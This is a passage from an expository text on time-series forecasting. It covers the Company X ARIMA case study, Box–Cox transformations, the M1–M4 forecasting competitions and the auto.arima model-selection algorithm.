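The autocorrelations give rough starting values of −0.58 for φ and −0.42 for Θ. Better estimates are those that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. For any pair of coefficients, the errors follow from rearranging the model:

e(t) = w(t) − φ w(t−1) − Θ e(t−12)

Prothero calculated the sum of squares for a grid of coefficient values and drew it as a contour map. The lowest point was at φ = −0.45 and Θ = −0.81. A computer search gave −0.47 and −0.81, with standard errors of 0.11 and 0.07. (The thesis gives Θ as +0.81 because it uses Box and Jenkins's minus-sign convention.) The sum of squares rose fairly slowly around the minimum. With φ at −0.50, moving Θ from −0.80 to −0.60 raised it by only 7 per cent.

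The value of φ means that when growth is unusually fast in one month, about half of the excess tends to reverse the next month. The errors have a standard deviation of about 17 per cent of a month's sales, compared with 3.7 per cent for the airline series.

The calculation needs errors from the twelve months before the data begin. An analyst can set them to zero, but any resulting inaccuracy shrinks by only 19 per cent a year, so 35 per cent of it remains after five years. Box and Jenkins recommended back-forecasting instead. A stationary series has the same autocorrelations in both directions of time, so the analyst can run the model backwards to "forecast" the months before the first observation. Once these forecasts have settled at the mean, the forward calculation starts from there. The computer package at Bath set the early errors to zero when forecasting Company X's sales. Replacing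 them with back-forecast errors changed the forecasts markedly, most of all at the seasonal peaks.

An analyst can also repeat the backward and forward passes. Box and Jenkins wrote that a second round would almost never be necessary, but Prothero found an exception in a Company X model that used a different transformation of the same sales. Θ was −0.80 after one round and −0.97 after eight. A value of −1 would mean a completely fixed seasonal pattern, so stopping after one round made the pattern appear to drift more. The forecasts hardly changed, with the one for November 1971 rising from 980 to 987.

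Current software usually avoids back-forecasting by computing the exact likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data would be under given coefficients. It does this with a Kalman filter, a procedure that works through the series one month at a time. The filter keeps estimates of everything that the next forecast depends on, here the latest value and the last twelve errors, along with their uncertainty. Each month, the software forecasts the next value, computes the variance F(t) of that forecast, compares the forecast with the actual value to get the error v(t), and corrects its estimates. With normally distributed errors, the logarithm of the likelihood is

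−½ × the sum over all months of [log 2πF(t) + v(t)²/F(t)]

and the software searches for the coefficients that make it as large as possible.

The unknown early errors are set to their average of zero and given their full variance. This makes F(t) larger at the beginning, so early forecast errors count for less. With Θ at −0.81, F(t) is about 66 per cent above the normal error variance in the first year, 26 per cent in the second and 14 per cent in the third. The term log 2πF(t) also penalizes values of Θ near −1, because F(t) falls more slowly for them. Least squares lacks this term, so it is more likely to produce estimates like −0.97 in short series.

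### Checking the residuals

With 64 values, chance alone rarely produces a residual autocorrelation larger in size than about 0.25, which is two standard errors. Two of the first 24 exceeded this limit: −0.29 at lag 7 and 0.34 at lag 11. Chatfield and Prothero were not alarmed, because the model could not have fully explained the autocorrelation at lag 11 and about one value in twenty exceeds the limit by chance.

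They also used the Box–Pierce test, which judges many autocorrelations together:

Q = n (r1² + r2² + … + rK²)

Here n is the number of values and rk is the residual autocorrelation at lag k. If the residuals are white noise, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are K minus the number of estimated coefficients. Over 36 lags, Q was 29.1, below the 48.6 needed to reject the model at the 5 per cent level.

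This test is too lenient in short series. The autocorrelation at lag k uses only n − k pairs of values, which makes Q too small on average. In 1978 Greta Ljung and George Box proposed a correction that most software now uses:

Q = n(n + 2) [r1²/(n − 1) + r2²/(n − 2) + … + rK²/(n − K)]

For Company X, the correction makes the result depend on the number of lags. Prothero's residual autocorrelations give a Ljung–Box statistic of 21.0 over the first 12 lags (one year), above the critical value of 18.3, so the test rejects the model. Over 24 lags the statistic is 28.0, below the critical value of 33.9, and the test does not reject it.

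Another check is to add a term and see whether it helps. Prothero added a second seasonal error, at lag 24. Its coefficient was only −0.10, and the residual variance did not fall.

### Forecasts that looked too high

The model forecast sales of 1,221 for November 1971, 36 per cent more than in the previous November. Chatfield and Prothero rejected the forecasts by eye, and the sales figures support their judgement. November sales had never grown by much more than 30 per cent in a year, and growth had recently stopped, with sales of 1,780 in the first five months of 1971 against 1,789 a year earlier. The 95 per cent limits for November were 899 either side of the forecast, too wide to be of much use for planning production.

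They then tried three other models, including the airline model, each with one monthly and one seasonal coefficient. The table gives the standard deviation of the residuals, the Box–Pierce statistic, and the typical forecast errors (root mean squared errors) for the last 17 months from models fitted to the first 60 months. The errors are approximate percentages of sales.

| Model | Residuals | Q, 36 lags | Error, 1 month ahead | Error, 6 months | Error, 12 months |
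|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0)(0,1,1)12, the original | 17% | 29.1 | 18% | 19% | 31% |
| (0,1,1)(0,1,1)12, the airline model | 17% | 33.9 | 19% | 19% | 32% |
| (1,1,0)(1,1,0)12 | 19% | 38.6 | 24% | 25% | 35% |
| (0,1,1)(1,1,0)12 | 19% | 35.9 | 24% | 25% | 34% |

All four models passed the Box–Pierce test. The airline model's forecasts were almost the same as the original's, but the two models with a seasonal past value gave much lower forecasts. The (1,1,0)(1,1,0)12 model forecast 992 for November 1971. Even with large changes to its coefficients, that forecast stayed between 978 and 1,025, so the choice of model affected the forecasts far more than the precision of the coefficient estimates did.

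Prothero preferred the (1,1,0)(1,1,0)12 model, although it fitted worse and had larger errors at all three distances in the table. One argument for it was that it forecast more consistently. The original model had forecast very well from December 1969 but very poorly from May 1970, and the firm now needed forecasts from another May. The measured errors also came from a short test period, with only six forecasts twelve months ahead. Even so, Prothero chose the model on subjective grounds, against the measured errors, and called this unsatisfactory.

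### The dispute over logarithms

In the discussion published with the 1973 paper, the statistician Granville Tunnicliffe Wilson argued that taking logarithms had caused the problem. Company X's sales had grown roughly along a straight line, with seasonal swings proportional to the level. Taking logarithms makes the swings equal but bends the line. Prothero illustrates this with a series that starts at 100 and grows by 5 a month. It grows by 5 per cent a month at first but by only 1.7 per cent once it reaches 300, so its logarithm rises more and more slowly.

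The steep beginning affected the forecasts because the original model, with Θ at −0.81, still gave the first year considerable weight in 1971. The (1,1,0)(1,1,0)12 model's forecasts are more plausible because it uses only the latest 26 months, when the logarithms were close to a straight line.

Tunnicliffe Wilson's remedy was a transformation between the logarithm and no transformation at all. The statisticians George Box and David Cox had proposed a family of such transformations in 1964:

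(y^λ − 1)/λ if λ is not zero, and log y if λ is zero

With λ = 1 the series keeps its shape, and λ = 0.5 is equivalent to taking square roots. The analyst can estimate λ together with the other coefficients by maximum likelihood. Logarithms of sales are much smaller numbers than sales, so the sums of squares for different values of λ are not directly comparable, and the likelihood includes a correction for the change of scale.

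Tunnicliffe Wilson kept the (1,1,0)(0,1,1)12 form and estimated λ at 0.34 from the first 60 months. Prothero later obtained 0.23 from all 77 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.36. The forecasts from May 1971 changed considerably:

| Month | Sales a year earlier | Forecast with logarithms | Forecast with λ = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1971 | 257 | 286 ± 103 | 275 ± 83 |
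| August 1971 | 404 | 562 ± 315 | 493 ± 176 |
| November 1971 | 895 | 1,221 ± 899 | 980 ± 393 |
| May 1972 | 272 | 314 ± 300 | 310 ± 228 |

The power transformation also did better on the 17 months held back for testing. The average absolute error fell only from 51.8 to 49.2 for forecasts one month ahead, but from 124.3 to 79.6 for forecasts six months ahead, because a trend with the wrong curvature causes larger errors further ahead.

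Box and Jenkins took up Tunnicliffe Wilson's argument in a 1973 reply. Chatfield and Prothero answered that the extra complication improved accuracy too little to be worthwhile. In the thesis, Prothero accepted that the logarithm had caused the poor forecasts but still doubted the remedy. Without the first year of data, the estimate of λ fell to 0.16 and its confidence interval included zero, the value that corresponds to the logarithm. An analyst would therefore have to keep re-estimating λ as sales came in. The procedure is also somewhat circular, because the analyst needs a model to estimate λ, but the autocorrelations used to choose the model depend on λ.

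Tunnicliffe Wilson had also suggested a way to avoid a transformation. If sales are a straight line multiplied by a seasonal factor, (a + bt)s(t), the seasonal difference is 12b s(t), which repeats every year, so a second seasonal difference removes it. But two seasonal differences use up 24 of the 77 observations.

The Holt–Winters method, a form of exponential smoothing, can also combine a straight-line trend with seasonal factors that multiply it, without transforming the data. In Prothero's final comparison on Company X, its average error was 44.9 one month ahead and 52.3 six months ahead, compared with 50.9 and 77.3 for the ARIMA model with a power transformation. The simpler method suited this series better, though 17 months of one firm's sales are weak evidence about other series. The forecasting competitions compared such methods on thousands of series.

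### Power transformations on other series

Both sides had argued from a single series. Nelson and Granger (1979), in *Experience with Using the Box-Cox Transformation When Forecasting Economic Time Series*, tried the transformation on 21 American economic series, keeping the last 20 values of each for testing. Forecasting from logarithms instead of the untransformed data reduced errors by 1 to 2 per cent one period ahead and by 2 to 7 per cent ten periods ahead, depending on how the forecasts were converted back. Estimating λ brought almost no gain one period ahead, and ten periods ahead it either brought no real gain or increased errors by up to 4 per cent.

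The estimates of λ ran from −1.52 to 6.62. Maximum likelihood assumes normally distributed errors, and only five of the 21 series seemed to have them after the transformation. Even when the assumption holds, estimates from short series can be far off. Nelson and Granger simulated 100 series that needed no transformation, so the true λ was 1, but their estimates from 100 values of each series ranged from −0.46 to 2.46. When the simulated data did need a transformation, using one improved the forecasts, so the difficulty is recognising such series in advance.

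In *Does the Box-Cox transformation help in forecasting macroeconomic time series?*, Proietti and Lütkepohl (2011) studied a much larger sample of 530 monthly series on industrial production and retail turnover in Europe and the United States. Their method of estimating λ does not assume normal errors. Transforming the data significantly improved forecasts one month ahead in about a fifth of the series, and the relevant transformation was usually the logarithm. The estimate of λ differed significantly from 1 in 99 series, but in 94 of those it was compatible with zero. An analyst who only chose between logarithms and the original data would therefore have lost little accuracy.

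The evidence for transforming the data became weaker at longer forecast horizons, but for Company X transforming helped most six months ahead. Company X is probably unusual because its sales tripled in five years from a small base, which makes the logarithms curve much more than slow growth does.

Some current programs restrict λ to a few simple values. According to Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Box-Cox Transformation for Time Series*, the software searches for the best λ and then rounds it to 0.5 or the nearest whole number. Rounding avoids false precision, but a small change in the estimate can then lead to a different transformation. For example, Company X's estimates of 0.34 and 0.23 could be rounded to 0.5 (a square root) and 0 (a logarithm).

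### How much 64 observations can settle

After differencing, Company X's data cover five years and four months. That is enough to show that φ is negative, since the estimate is more than four standard errors from zero. The yearly pattern is less certain, because each calendar month appears only five or six times. Chatfield and Prothero could not reliably calculate the autocorrelations at lags 36 and 48 that would have helped them choose between a seasonal past value and a seasonal past error.

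The data did not settle the differencing either. Taking the ordinary difference after the seasonal one raised the variance from 0.0101 to 0.0112, which suggests it was unnecessary. Prothero fitted a (0,0,2)(0,1,1)12 model, with a constant and only the seasonal difference, to the power-transformed sales. It fitted almost as well as the model with both differences and passed the same checks. But its forecast limits were half as wide twelve months ahead and a third as wide two years ahead, because shocks to the level soon die out in this model but are permanent in the model with both differences.

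Prothero compared each model's implied forecast errors with its actual errors over the last 17 months. For forecasts twelve months ahead, the actual mean squared error was 38 per cent of the implied value for the model with both differences and 126 per cent for the model with one. This favours the single difference, but it depends on six forecasts that overlap in time, and Prothero thought it unwise to reject the original model on that basis. A firm deciding how much stock to hold would therefore have had little evidence for choosing between the two sets of limits.

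The analyst therefore has to make many of the decisions. Chatfield and Prothero chose the transformation from a graph, chose the differences and terms from uncertain autocorrelations, left lag 11 unexplained, and rejected the forecasts because they looked wrong. Prothero expected that other practitioners would probably have chosen different models. Software can now choose the terms with a score such as the AICc, but someone still has to notice an implausible forecast, such as 36 per cent growth after five months with no growth.

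Knowledge of the business can also replace some of the modelling. In their reply, Box and Jenkins had cited forecasts of telephone installations and removals in Wisconsin, and Lauritzen (1974) re-examined the data in *Note on a Case-Study in Box-Jenkins Seasonal Forecasting of Time Series*. The ARIMA model for removals was complicated, with past values at lags 3, 12 and 15 and past errors at lags 9, 12 and 13. Lauritzen suspected that these terms were making up for the varying number of weekdays in a month. A simple rule took removals per weekday in the same month a year earlier, added 5 per cent for growth, and multiplied by the number of weekdays in the month being forecast. Over the next 24 months, its average error was about 5 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the ARIMA model.

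## The forecasting competitions since 1979: ARIMA against simpler methods

Holt–Winters forecast Company X's sales better than the ARIMA models did, but one series cannot show which method is better in general. Forecasting competitions test many methods on many series by comparing the forecasts with later values that the forecasters have not seen. From 1979 to the early 1990s, their organisers repeatedly found that simple methods were at least as accurate on average as ARIMA models chosen by Box and Jenkins's procedure. Automatic ARIMA programs now forecast the same data about as accurately as exponential smoothing does.

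### The 1979 study and the M1 competition

Earlier comparisons, published in 1974 and 1975, had favoured ARIMA. Each covered more than 100 economic series, and Box-Jenkins models forecast about two-thirds of them more accurately than Holt–Winters did. Chatfield (1978), in *The Holt-Winters Forecasting Procedure*, thought the comparison unfair because an analyst had chosen each ARIMA model individually, while a computer had applied the same version of Holt–Winters to every seasonal series. One of these series, the number of television licences, lost its seasonal pattern after four or five years. Chatfield switched to a non-seasonal version of Holt–Winters for this series and cut its mean squared error by more than half, whereas the Box-Jenkins model's error had been only 30 to 40 per cent lower than that of the automatic version.

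Makridakis and Hibon (1979), in *Accuracy of Forecasting*, compared forecasting methods on 111 time series. Simple exponential smoothing had a lower overall MAPE than the Box-Jenkins (ARIMA) models, and so did Naive 2, by a smaller margin. Naive 2 removes the seasonal pattern, repeats the last value, and puts the pattern back. Many statisticians rejected these results when Makridakis and Hibon presented them to the Royal Statistical Society in London. Critics blamed the poor ARIMA forecasts on Makridakis's lack of skill with the method. Five years earlier, Jenkins had insisted that the human brain builds models best, according to R-bloggers' *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*.

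Makridakis then organised a larger competition, now called M1, in which specialists ran their own methods. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) compared 24 methods on up to 1,001 series from firms, industries and countries. The competitors forecast 181 yearly series six years ahead, 203 quarterly series eight quarters ahead and 617 monthly series eighteen months ahead. Most methods ran automatically, but the Box-Jenkins models took more than an hour per series, so Allan Andersen fitted them to only 111 series, every ninth one starting with the fourth.

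Andersen followed the usual Box-Jenkins cycle for each series. If a series seemed to grow exponentially, Andersen usually also fitted a model to its logarithms and compared both sets of forecasts with the past data by eye. Andersen replaced any model that predicted negative values but otherwise left the forecasts unchanged.

M1 had no single winner, because the ranking changed with the accuracy measure, the type of data and the forecast horizon. Armstrong and Lusk's *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (1983) collected responses from competitors and outside experts. One outside expert, Everette Gardner of the US Navy, saw no important advantage for Box-Jenkins. Another, the business forecaster Robert McLaughlin, examined forecasts one to twelve months ahead for 68 monthly series. The naive forecast had a MAPE of 20.0 per cent, and the best of 15 methods reduced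 this by 38 per cent. But only six of the 15 beat Naive 2, the seasonally adjusted naive forecast, so most of the improvement came from predicting the seasonal pattern.

Simple methods did especially well on data from firms, while more sophisticated ones did best on macroeconomic data. On yearly series, the Box-Jenkins models did no better than simple exponential smoothing, which ignores trends. Makridakis and colleagues suspected that the ARIMA models had extended past trends too far.

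M1 judged each method from a single starting point per series, so its results were partly a matter of luck. David Pack, a forecaster at Union Carbide, illustrated this with Box and Jenkins's airline model. He forecast one to twelve months ahead from each of seven consecutive months, and the largest mean squared error was 2.4 times the smallest. Andersen and another competitor, Robert Carbone, therefore moved the starting point through the test data of all 111 series and collected 1,528 one-step errors for each of two methods. From the single starting point, the MAPE was 10.3 per cent for Box-Jenkins and 9.8 per cent for an automatic method called AEP. With all the starting points, it was 9.8 per cent for Box-Jenkins and 10.2 per cent for AEP. Carbone considered these differences minor, but the ranking reversed. A gap of half a percentage point in M1 is therefore weak evidence that one method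 is better.

### M2, M3 and M4

In the M2 competition, the organisers tested whether knowledge of the business would improve forecasts. They used only 29 series, 23 from four companies and six macroeconomic, according to the University of Nicosia's *M2 competition*. Forecasters could add their own judgement and ask the companies for more information. *The M2-competition* (1993) reports that the judgement and extra information made little or no difference to accuracy. Simple exponential smoothing and Naive 2 again had lower errors than Box-Jenkins.

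M3, published in 2000, had 3,003 series. The best method was Theta, which combines a long-run straight line with simple exponential smoothing. The organisers measured accuracy with the symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE, which divides each error by the average of the actual value and the forecast. Theta's sMAPE was 13.0 per cent, compared with 14.0 per cent for an automatic Box-Jenkins program. M4 followed in 2018 with 100,000 series. Its two best entries combined standard forecasting methods with machine learning, but most entries that used only machine learning did worse than Naive 2.

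The published scores are hard to compare because the organisers changed their accuracy measures. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos therefore ran the same programs on the M1, M3 and M4 data in *Forecasting in social settings* (2020). In the table, ETS is a program that chooses among versions of exponential smoothing, and ARIMA is a program that chooses p, d and q automatically. FFORMA, the M4 runner-up, uses machine learning to weight the forecasts of several standard methods. MAPE is in per cent.

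| Method | M1 MAPE | M1 MASE | M3 MAPE | M3 MASE | M4 MAPE | M4 MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFORMA | 15.9 | 1.28 | 18.4 | 1.11 | 14.3 | 1.17 |
| Average of ETS and ARIMA | 17.4 | 1.32 | 18.7 | 1.13 | 14.9 | 1.22 |
| ETS | 17.7 | 1.35 | 18.7 | 1.16 | 15.6 | 1.27 |
| ARIMA | 18.9 | 1.38 | 19.8 | 1.18 | 15.2 | 1.24 |
| Theta | 20.3 | 1.41 | 17.9 | 1.16 | 14.7 | 1.30 |
| Simple smoothing, seasonally adjusted | 17.0 | 1.46 | 19.2 | 1.31 | 15.2 | 1.41 |
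| Naive 2 | 17.7 | 1.52 | 22.3 | 1.40 | 16.0 | 1.44 |
| Naive | 21.9 | 1.79 | 24.3 | 1.50 | 17.5 | 1.70 |

On the M1 data, ARIMA still has a higher MAPE than simple smoothing and even Naive 2. However, its MASE is lower than theirs on all three data sets. One likely reason is that MAPE gives more weight to forecasts that are too high. If the data are positive, a forecast of zero or more can be at most 100 per cent too low, but it can be too high by any percentage. Simple smoothing does not extend trends, so it is less likely to overshoot.

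ARIMA and ETS are close throughout. Makridakis and colleagues write that ARIMA overtook exponential smoothing in M3 and M4 once programs chose models with an information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters. Their table supports this for M4 but shows ETS slightly ahead on M3. The designers of current programs had access to the M1 and M3 data, so these scores may overstate the accuracy of methods developed after those competitions.

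### How a general model can lose to a special case

ARIMA can forecast less accurately than simple exponential smoothing, even though simple smoothing is itself an ARIMA(0,1,1) model. Jenkins argued in 1974 that forecasters might as well use the general method, since Holt–Winters was also a special case of ARIMA. Chatfield replied that the multiplicative version of Holt–Winters is not a special case, and that the ARIMA equivalent of the additive version is so complicated that no analyst would identify it. These objections do not explain the competition results for simple smoothing, which is a special case.

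Jenkins's argument would hold if the analyst knew the right model and its exact coefficients, and if the future followed that model. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the coefficients, and the estimation error can cost more than the extra terms gain. Suppose the changes in a series follow an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.1, so that ARIMA(1,1,0) is the correct model. If the error variance is σ², the one-step forecasts have approximately these error variances:

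- naive forecast, which ignores the coefficient: σ² ÷ (1 − 0.1²) = 1.010σ²
- correct model, with the coefficient estimated from n changes: σ² × (1 + 1/n), or 1.025σ² when n is 40.

The naive forecast is better here even though it comes from the wrong model. With 40 observations, the coefficient's absolute value has to be above about 0.16 before estimating it improves the forecast. Each additional coefficient adds roughly σ²/n to the error variance. Choosing the wrong p, d or q can add much more, especially at long horizons.

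Outliers make analysts more likely to choose the wrong ARIMA structure. The statistician Paul Newbold, who had run one of the studies that favoured ARIMA, examined the series on which exponential smoothing had clearly forecast better. He often found that unusual observations had led to the wrong structure. The usual test on the residuals almost never detected the problem, although many of the models had been tentative choices.

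Makridakis and colleagues think early forecasters made a basic mistake by assuming that the model that best fit past data would also forecast best. They also count it as a mistake to assume that patterns stay constant, and argue that changes in the underlying process affect simple methods less than complex ones.

In the M1 results, Box-Jenkins and other sophisticated methods did worst one period ahead and best about three or four periods ahead, which was puzzling because their coefficients are chosen to minimise one-period errors. In Armstrong and Lusk's collection, Makridakis suggested that these methods identified the overall trend correctly but could not follow the noisy movements from one period to the next, and he called for more research.

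### Taking the Box-Jenkins method apart

In 1997 Makridakis and Hibon tried to find out which step of the Box-Jenkins method caused its poor forecasts. By then, software could choose the models automatically. One such program was about as accurate as Andersen had been on his 111 series, so Makridakis and Hibon used it on all 1,001 series from M1. They changed one step at a time and compared the MAPE at each horizon.

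**Seasonal adjustment.** They divided each value by a seasonal index, fitted a non-seasonal model, and multiplied the forecasts by the index, rather than fitting seasonal ARIMA terms. For example, if July sales are usually 20 per cent above average, July's index is 1.2. This method improved the forecasts at every horizon, but the gains were small and not statistically significant.

Taking logarithms or another power transformation where needed also improved forecasts very slightly. The improvement grew with the forecast horizon but was statistically significant only at eighteen periods ahead. This gives some support for transforming, though much weaker support than the improvement for Company X does.

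Makridakis and Hibon next compared differencing with fitting a straight line and subtracting it. Differencing was slightly more accurate at short horizons and the straight line at long ones. This makes sense because differencing follows recent trends and the line follows long-run ones. Overall, the two were about equally accurate.

They then tried four ways of reducing, or damping, the trend in the forecasts:

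- a smoothed estimate of the trend that shrinks by a constant factor with each period ahead
- simple exponential smoothing, which extends the latest level as a flat line
- a fitted straight line, damped by a coefficient estimated from the data
- the latest change, damped in the same way.

If a series is currently rising by 10 units a month, the forecast without damping rises by 120 over the next year. With a damping factor of 0.8, the forecast monthly increases are 8, 6.4, 5.1 and so on, and the total rise is only 37.

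All four alternatives forecast better than differencing at every horizon, and they beat the straight line with few exceptions. ARMA models added to these trends were also slightly more accurate than the exponential smoothing methods that extended the trend in the same way. Makridakis and Hibon concluded that the main weakness of the Box-Jenkins method was how it handles trends (the "I" in ARIMA), not its autoregressive and moving-average terms.

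**Order selection.** Finally, they skipped the choice of p and q and applied the same model to every seasonally adjusted series. AR(1), AR(2) and ARMA(1,1) each forecast at least as well as the models the program had selected for individual series. MA(1) and MA(2) did worse at short horizons and better at long ones. Studying the autocorrelations and insisting on white-noise residuals had therefore not been necessary for forecasting accuracy.

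Makridakis and Hibon reused the M1 series, on which a method with damped trends had already been the most accurate at long horizons, so the success of damping in 1997 is not independent evidence. ARIMA models can also damp a trend. An ARIMA(1,1,0) without a constant does so, and an ARIMA(1,1,2) without a constant is equivalent to exponential smoothing with a damped trend. The problem was that analysts and programs often chose models whose forecasts extended a trend too far.

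### In defence of ARIMA

Newbold objected to settling the question by a competition. In M1, 22 of the 24 methods ran without human intervention, whereas a sensible forecaster would at least plot the data and look for outliers. The series were also not a random sample from any definable population, so Newbold saw no basis for formal statistical conclusions. He thought forecasters would learn more from detailed studies of single problems, in which the analyst could use everything known about the business.

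Several competitors disagreed. Robert Fildes of Manchester Business School pointed out that a stock-control system may have to forecast thousands of products every week, too many for individual attention. Makridakis cited Company X as a counterexample to Newbold's proposal, because even after that detailed case study, critics had accused Chatfield and Prothero of misusing the method.

*Comparing for Different Time Series Methods the Value of Technical Expertise* describes an experiment in which experts and people with limited training forecast 25 series with Box-Jenkins and two other methods. Carbone, who took part in the research, reported that accuracy did not improve with expertise, individual analysis or adjustment by judgement. The sample was small, but the M2 results are consistent with his finding.

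A stronger defence is that many of the test series were hard to forecast by any method. *Why didn't Box-Jenkins win (again)* (1983) examined the 111 series that Andersen had forecast and found that many were very short, had obvious structural breaks or contained little information about their own future. It concluded that if such series are typical, forecasting from past values alone will often fail whatever the method. In Armstrong and Lusk's collection, Pack argued that ARIMA and exponential smoothing both forecast badly when a series moves almost at random, so including many such series hides any advantage that ARIMA has on the others.

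Short series can explain why ARIMA lost, because coefficients estimated from few observations are less accurate. Uninformative series can explain only why the methods performed similarly. Chatfield thought the Box-Jenkins method needed at least 50 observations to have a good chance of working. The M3 organisers accepted yearly series with as few as 14 observations, quarterly series with 16 and monthly series with 48, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition*. The results are therefore most relevant to firms with short records. A firm with twenty years of stable monthly data has less reason to expect ARIMA to lose.

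The case for Box-Jenkins also depends on the accuracy measure. Andersen recalculated the M1 results for monthly and quarterly series using a geometric average of squared errors, which reduces the influence of a few very large errors. By this measure, Box-Jenkins was slightly more accurate than the simpler methods at short horizons, much as in the 1974 study. At long horizons, the choice of method hardly mattered.

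*In defense of ARIMA modeling* (Pack, 1990) answered a 1986 study that had found exponential smoothing usually better than ARIMA for department-store sales. Pack argued that the study covered too few series to justify this conclusion. It had also left out an important strength of ARIMA, which is that an analyst can add terms for promotions and other interventions, calendar effects and outliers. Such terms could matter for the airline series, where the date of Easter probably caused the worst forecast for 1960. But the benefit of adding this information does not show that a basic ARIMA model forecasts better from past values alone.

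### Prediction intervals that are too narrow

A firm deciding how much safety stock to hold also needs to know how far the forecast may be wrong. Makridakis and colleagues measured the share of outcomes that fell inside the 95 per cent intervals of ETS and ARIMA on the M1 and M3 data. The share was as low as 76.8 per cent and never above 95 per cent, depending on the data set, method and horizon. ARIMA did particularly badly. In the worst case, about 23 outcomes in 100 fell outside the interval instead of five. If the errors were normally distributed, their true standard deviation would be about 1.6 times the one the program calculated.

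They give three reasons, two of which came up with the airline series. The usual calculation treats the chosen model as correct, and it treats the model's coefficients as exact. They think treating the model as correct is probably the most important of the three. For Company X, the choice of model alone could halve the width of the twelve-month limits.

Errors in the coefficients usually matter less. In the example with 40 observations, allowing for one estimated coefficient would widen the one-step interval by only about 1 per cent. The effect grows with the number of coefficients but is unlikely on its own to explain coverage as low as 77 per cent. The third reason is that most programs assume normal errors, while real data often have more extreme errors than a normal distribution implies.

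Wider intervals contain more outcomes, but very wide ones are useless for planning. The M4 organisers therefore used a version of a score that the statistician Robert Winkler had proposed in 1972. For a 95 per cent interval, the score is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. If the interval runs from 80 to 120 and the outcome is 110, the score is the width, 40. If the outcome is 123, the score is 40 + 40 × 3 = 160.

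FFORMA combines the intervals of several methods, so its intervals do not depend on a single model being correct. It chooses the weights to give the right coverage without unnecessary width. On the M1 and M3 data, its intervals contained an average of 94.5 per cent of outcomes.

### Why averaging forecasts works

Averages of several methods did well from the beginning. In 1979, Makridakis and Hibon found that a combination was more accurate than the individual methods in it. In M1, Winkler entered a simple average of six automatic methods, mostly versions of exponential smoothing. In pairwise comparisons on the 1,001 series, it beat each individual method between 53 and 70 per cent of the time.

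Averaging works because different methods make partly different errors, which tend to cancel. If two unbiased forecasts have error standard deviations s1 and s2 and their errors have a correlation r, the error variance of their average is

(s1² + s2² + 2 r s1 s2) ÷ 4

Suppose the errors of two forecasts have standard deviations of 10 and 12 and a correlation of 0.6. The error of their average then has a variance of (100 + 144 + 144) ÷ 4 = 97 and a standard deviation of 9.8. The average is slightly better than the better forecast, even though half of it comes from the worse one. If the correlation were 0.9, the standard deviation would be 10.7, and the better forecast alone would be more accurate.

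Winkler also entered a weighted average, with weights based on the variances and correlations of past fitting errors. It beat individual methods 56 per cent of the time on average, compared with 59 per cent for the simple average. Giving better methods more weight should help in theory, but the forecaster has to estimate the weights. Winkler and Makridakis later found that simpler weights, based only on the size of each method's past errors, could do better than equal weights.

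Gardner doubted that the gain was worth the trouble. The simple average did not beat all its components on median or squared errors, and a firm would have to maintain six methods instead of one. The average of ETS and ARIMA needs only two methods. In the table above, it is at least as accurate as the better of the two on every data set by both measures, and it comes close to the more complex FFORMA.

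Choosing a method for each series could in principle do better still. Makridakis and colleagues cite research suggesting that a forecaster who knew in advance which method would suit each series could reduce errors by up to 30 per cent, compared with using the best single method throughout. Past accuracy is an unreliable guide to that choice, though it can work when conditions are stable or one method clearly dominates. The competitions may also favour averages because the organisers hide what each series measures. A forecaster inside a firm knows whether a series tracks ice cream or spare parts, and can sometimes use this to rule out a method.

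## Automatic ARIMA: choosing models for millions of series

Many firms need monthly forecasts for more than a thousand products and may have nobody who can choose a model for each one. Andersen spent more than an hour on each series in M1, and at that pace a thousand products would take an analyst at least 25 working weeks. Programs that choose ARIMA models have existed since the 1980s, and much current software follows the method Hyndman and Khandakar published in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (2008). Their function, auto.arima, is in a package for the free statistical language R. The software company Nixtla describes its Python version as a mirror of theirs, and Google uses the same method inside a larger system.

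### The Hyndman–Khandakar algorithm

The algorithm first decides how many differences to take. It then searches for the other orders by fitting models and comparing their scores.

For seasonal data, the algorithm first chooses the number of seasonal differences, D. It uses the Canova–Hansen test, which takes a fixed seasonal pattern as its null hypothesis, and sets D = 1 only if the data provide strong evidence that the pattern changes. Hyndman and Khandakar avoided tests whose null hypothesis is a unit root, such as the one Franses extended, because they thought the extra differencing these tests lead to harms forecasts and widens prediction intervals. If D = 0, the model has to reproduce the yearly pattern from seasonal past values and past errors. Some later versions use a different seasonal test by default.

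The KPSS test then sets d, using the seasonally differenced data if D = 1. It adds up the deviations from the mean one by one. In a stationary series, positive and negative deviations soon offset each other, so the running total S(t) stays small. A random walk spends long stretches on one side of its mean, so the total becomes large. The test statistic is

(S(1)² + S(2)² + … + S(T)²) ÷ (T² × V)

where T is the number of values and V is an estimate of their variance that allows for autocorrelation. A statistic above 0.463 rejects stationarity at the 5 per cent level. The algorithm then differences the series and tests again, stopping at the first result that does not reject stationarity. By default it takes at most two ordinary differences, according to the textbook section *8.7 ARIMA modelling in R*.

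With d and D fixed, the algorithm fits four models:

- (2,d,2)(1,D,1)m
- (0,d,0)(0,D,0)m
- (1,d,0)(1,D,0)m
- (0,d,1)(0,D,1)m, which is the airline model when d and D are both 1.

For non-seasonal data, the algorithm drops the second bracket. The models include a constant unless d + D is 2 or more. The model with the lowest score becomes the current model, and the algorithm tries up to 17 variations on it. Eight change one of p, q, P and Q by one, eight change p and q together or P and Q together, and one adds or removes the constant. Whenever a variation scores lower, it becomes the current model and the search continues from there. The search ends when no variation improves the score.

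The algorithm rejects models that are very close to being non-stationary or non-invertible, and any model whose estimation fails. By default, p and q can go up to 5 and P and Q up to 2, which allows 324 combinations for each choice of d and D. The stepwise search fits only a fraction of them, so it can miss the model with the lowest score.

### The AICc

The 2008 article used Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, as the score. Current versions use the AICc, which adds a correction for short series. For a non-seasonal model, *8.6 Estimation and order selection*, from the same textbook, gives the correction as

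AICc = AIC + 2(p + q + k + 1)(p + q + k + 2) ÷ (T − p − q − k − 2)

with

AIC = −2 log L + 2(p + q + k + 1)

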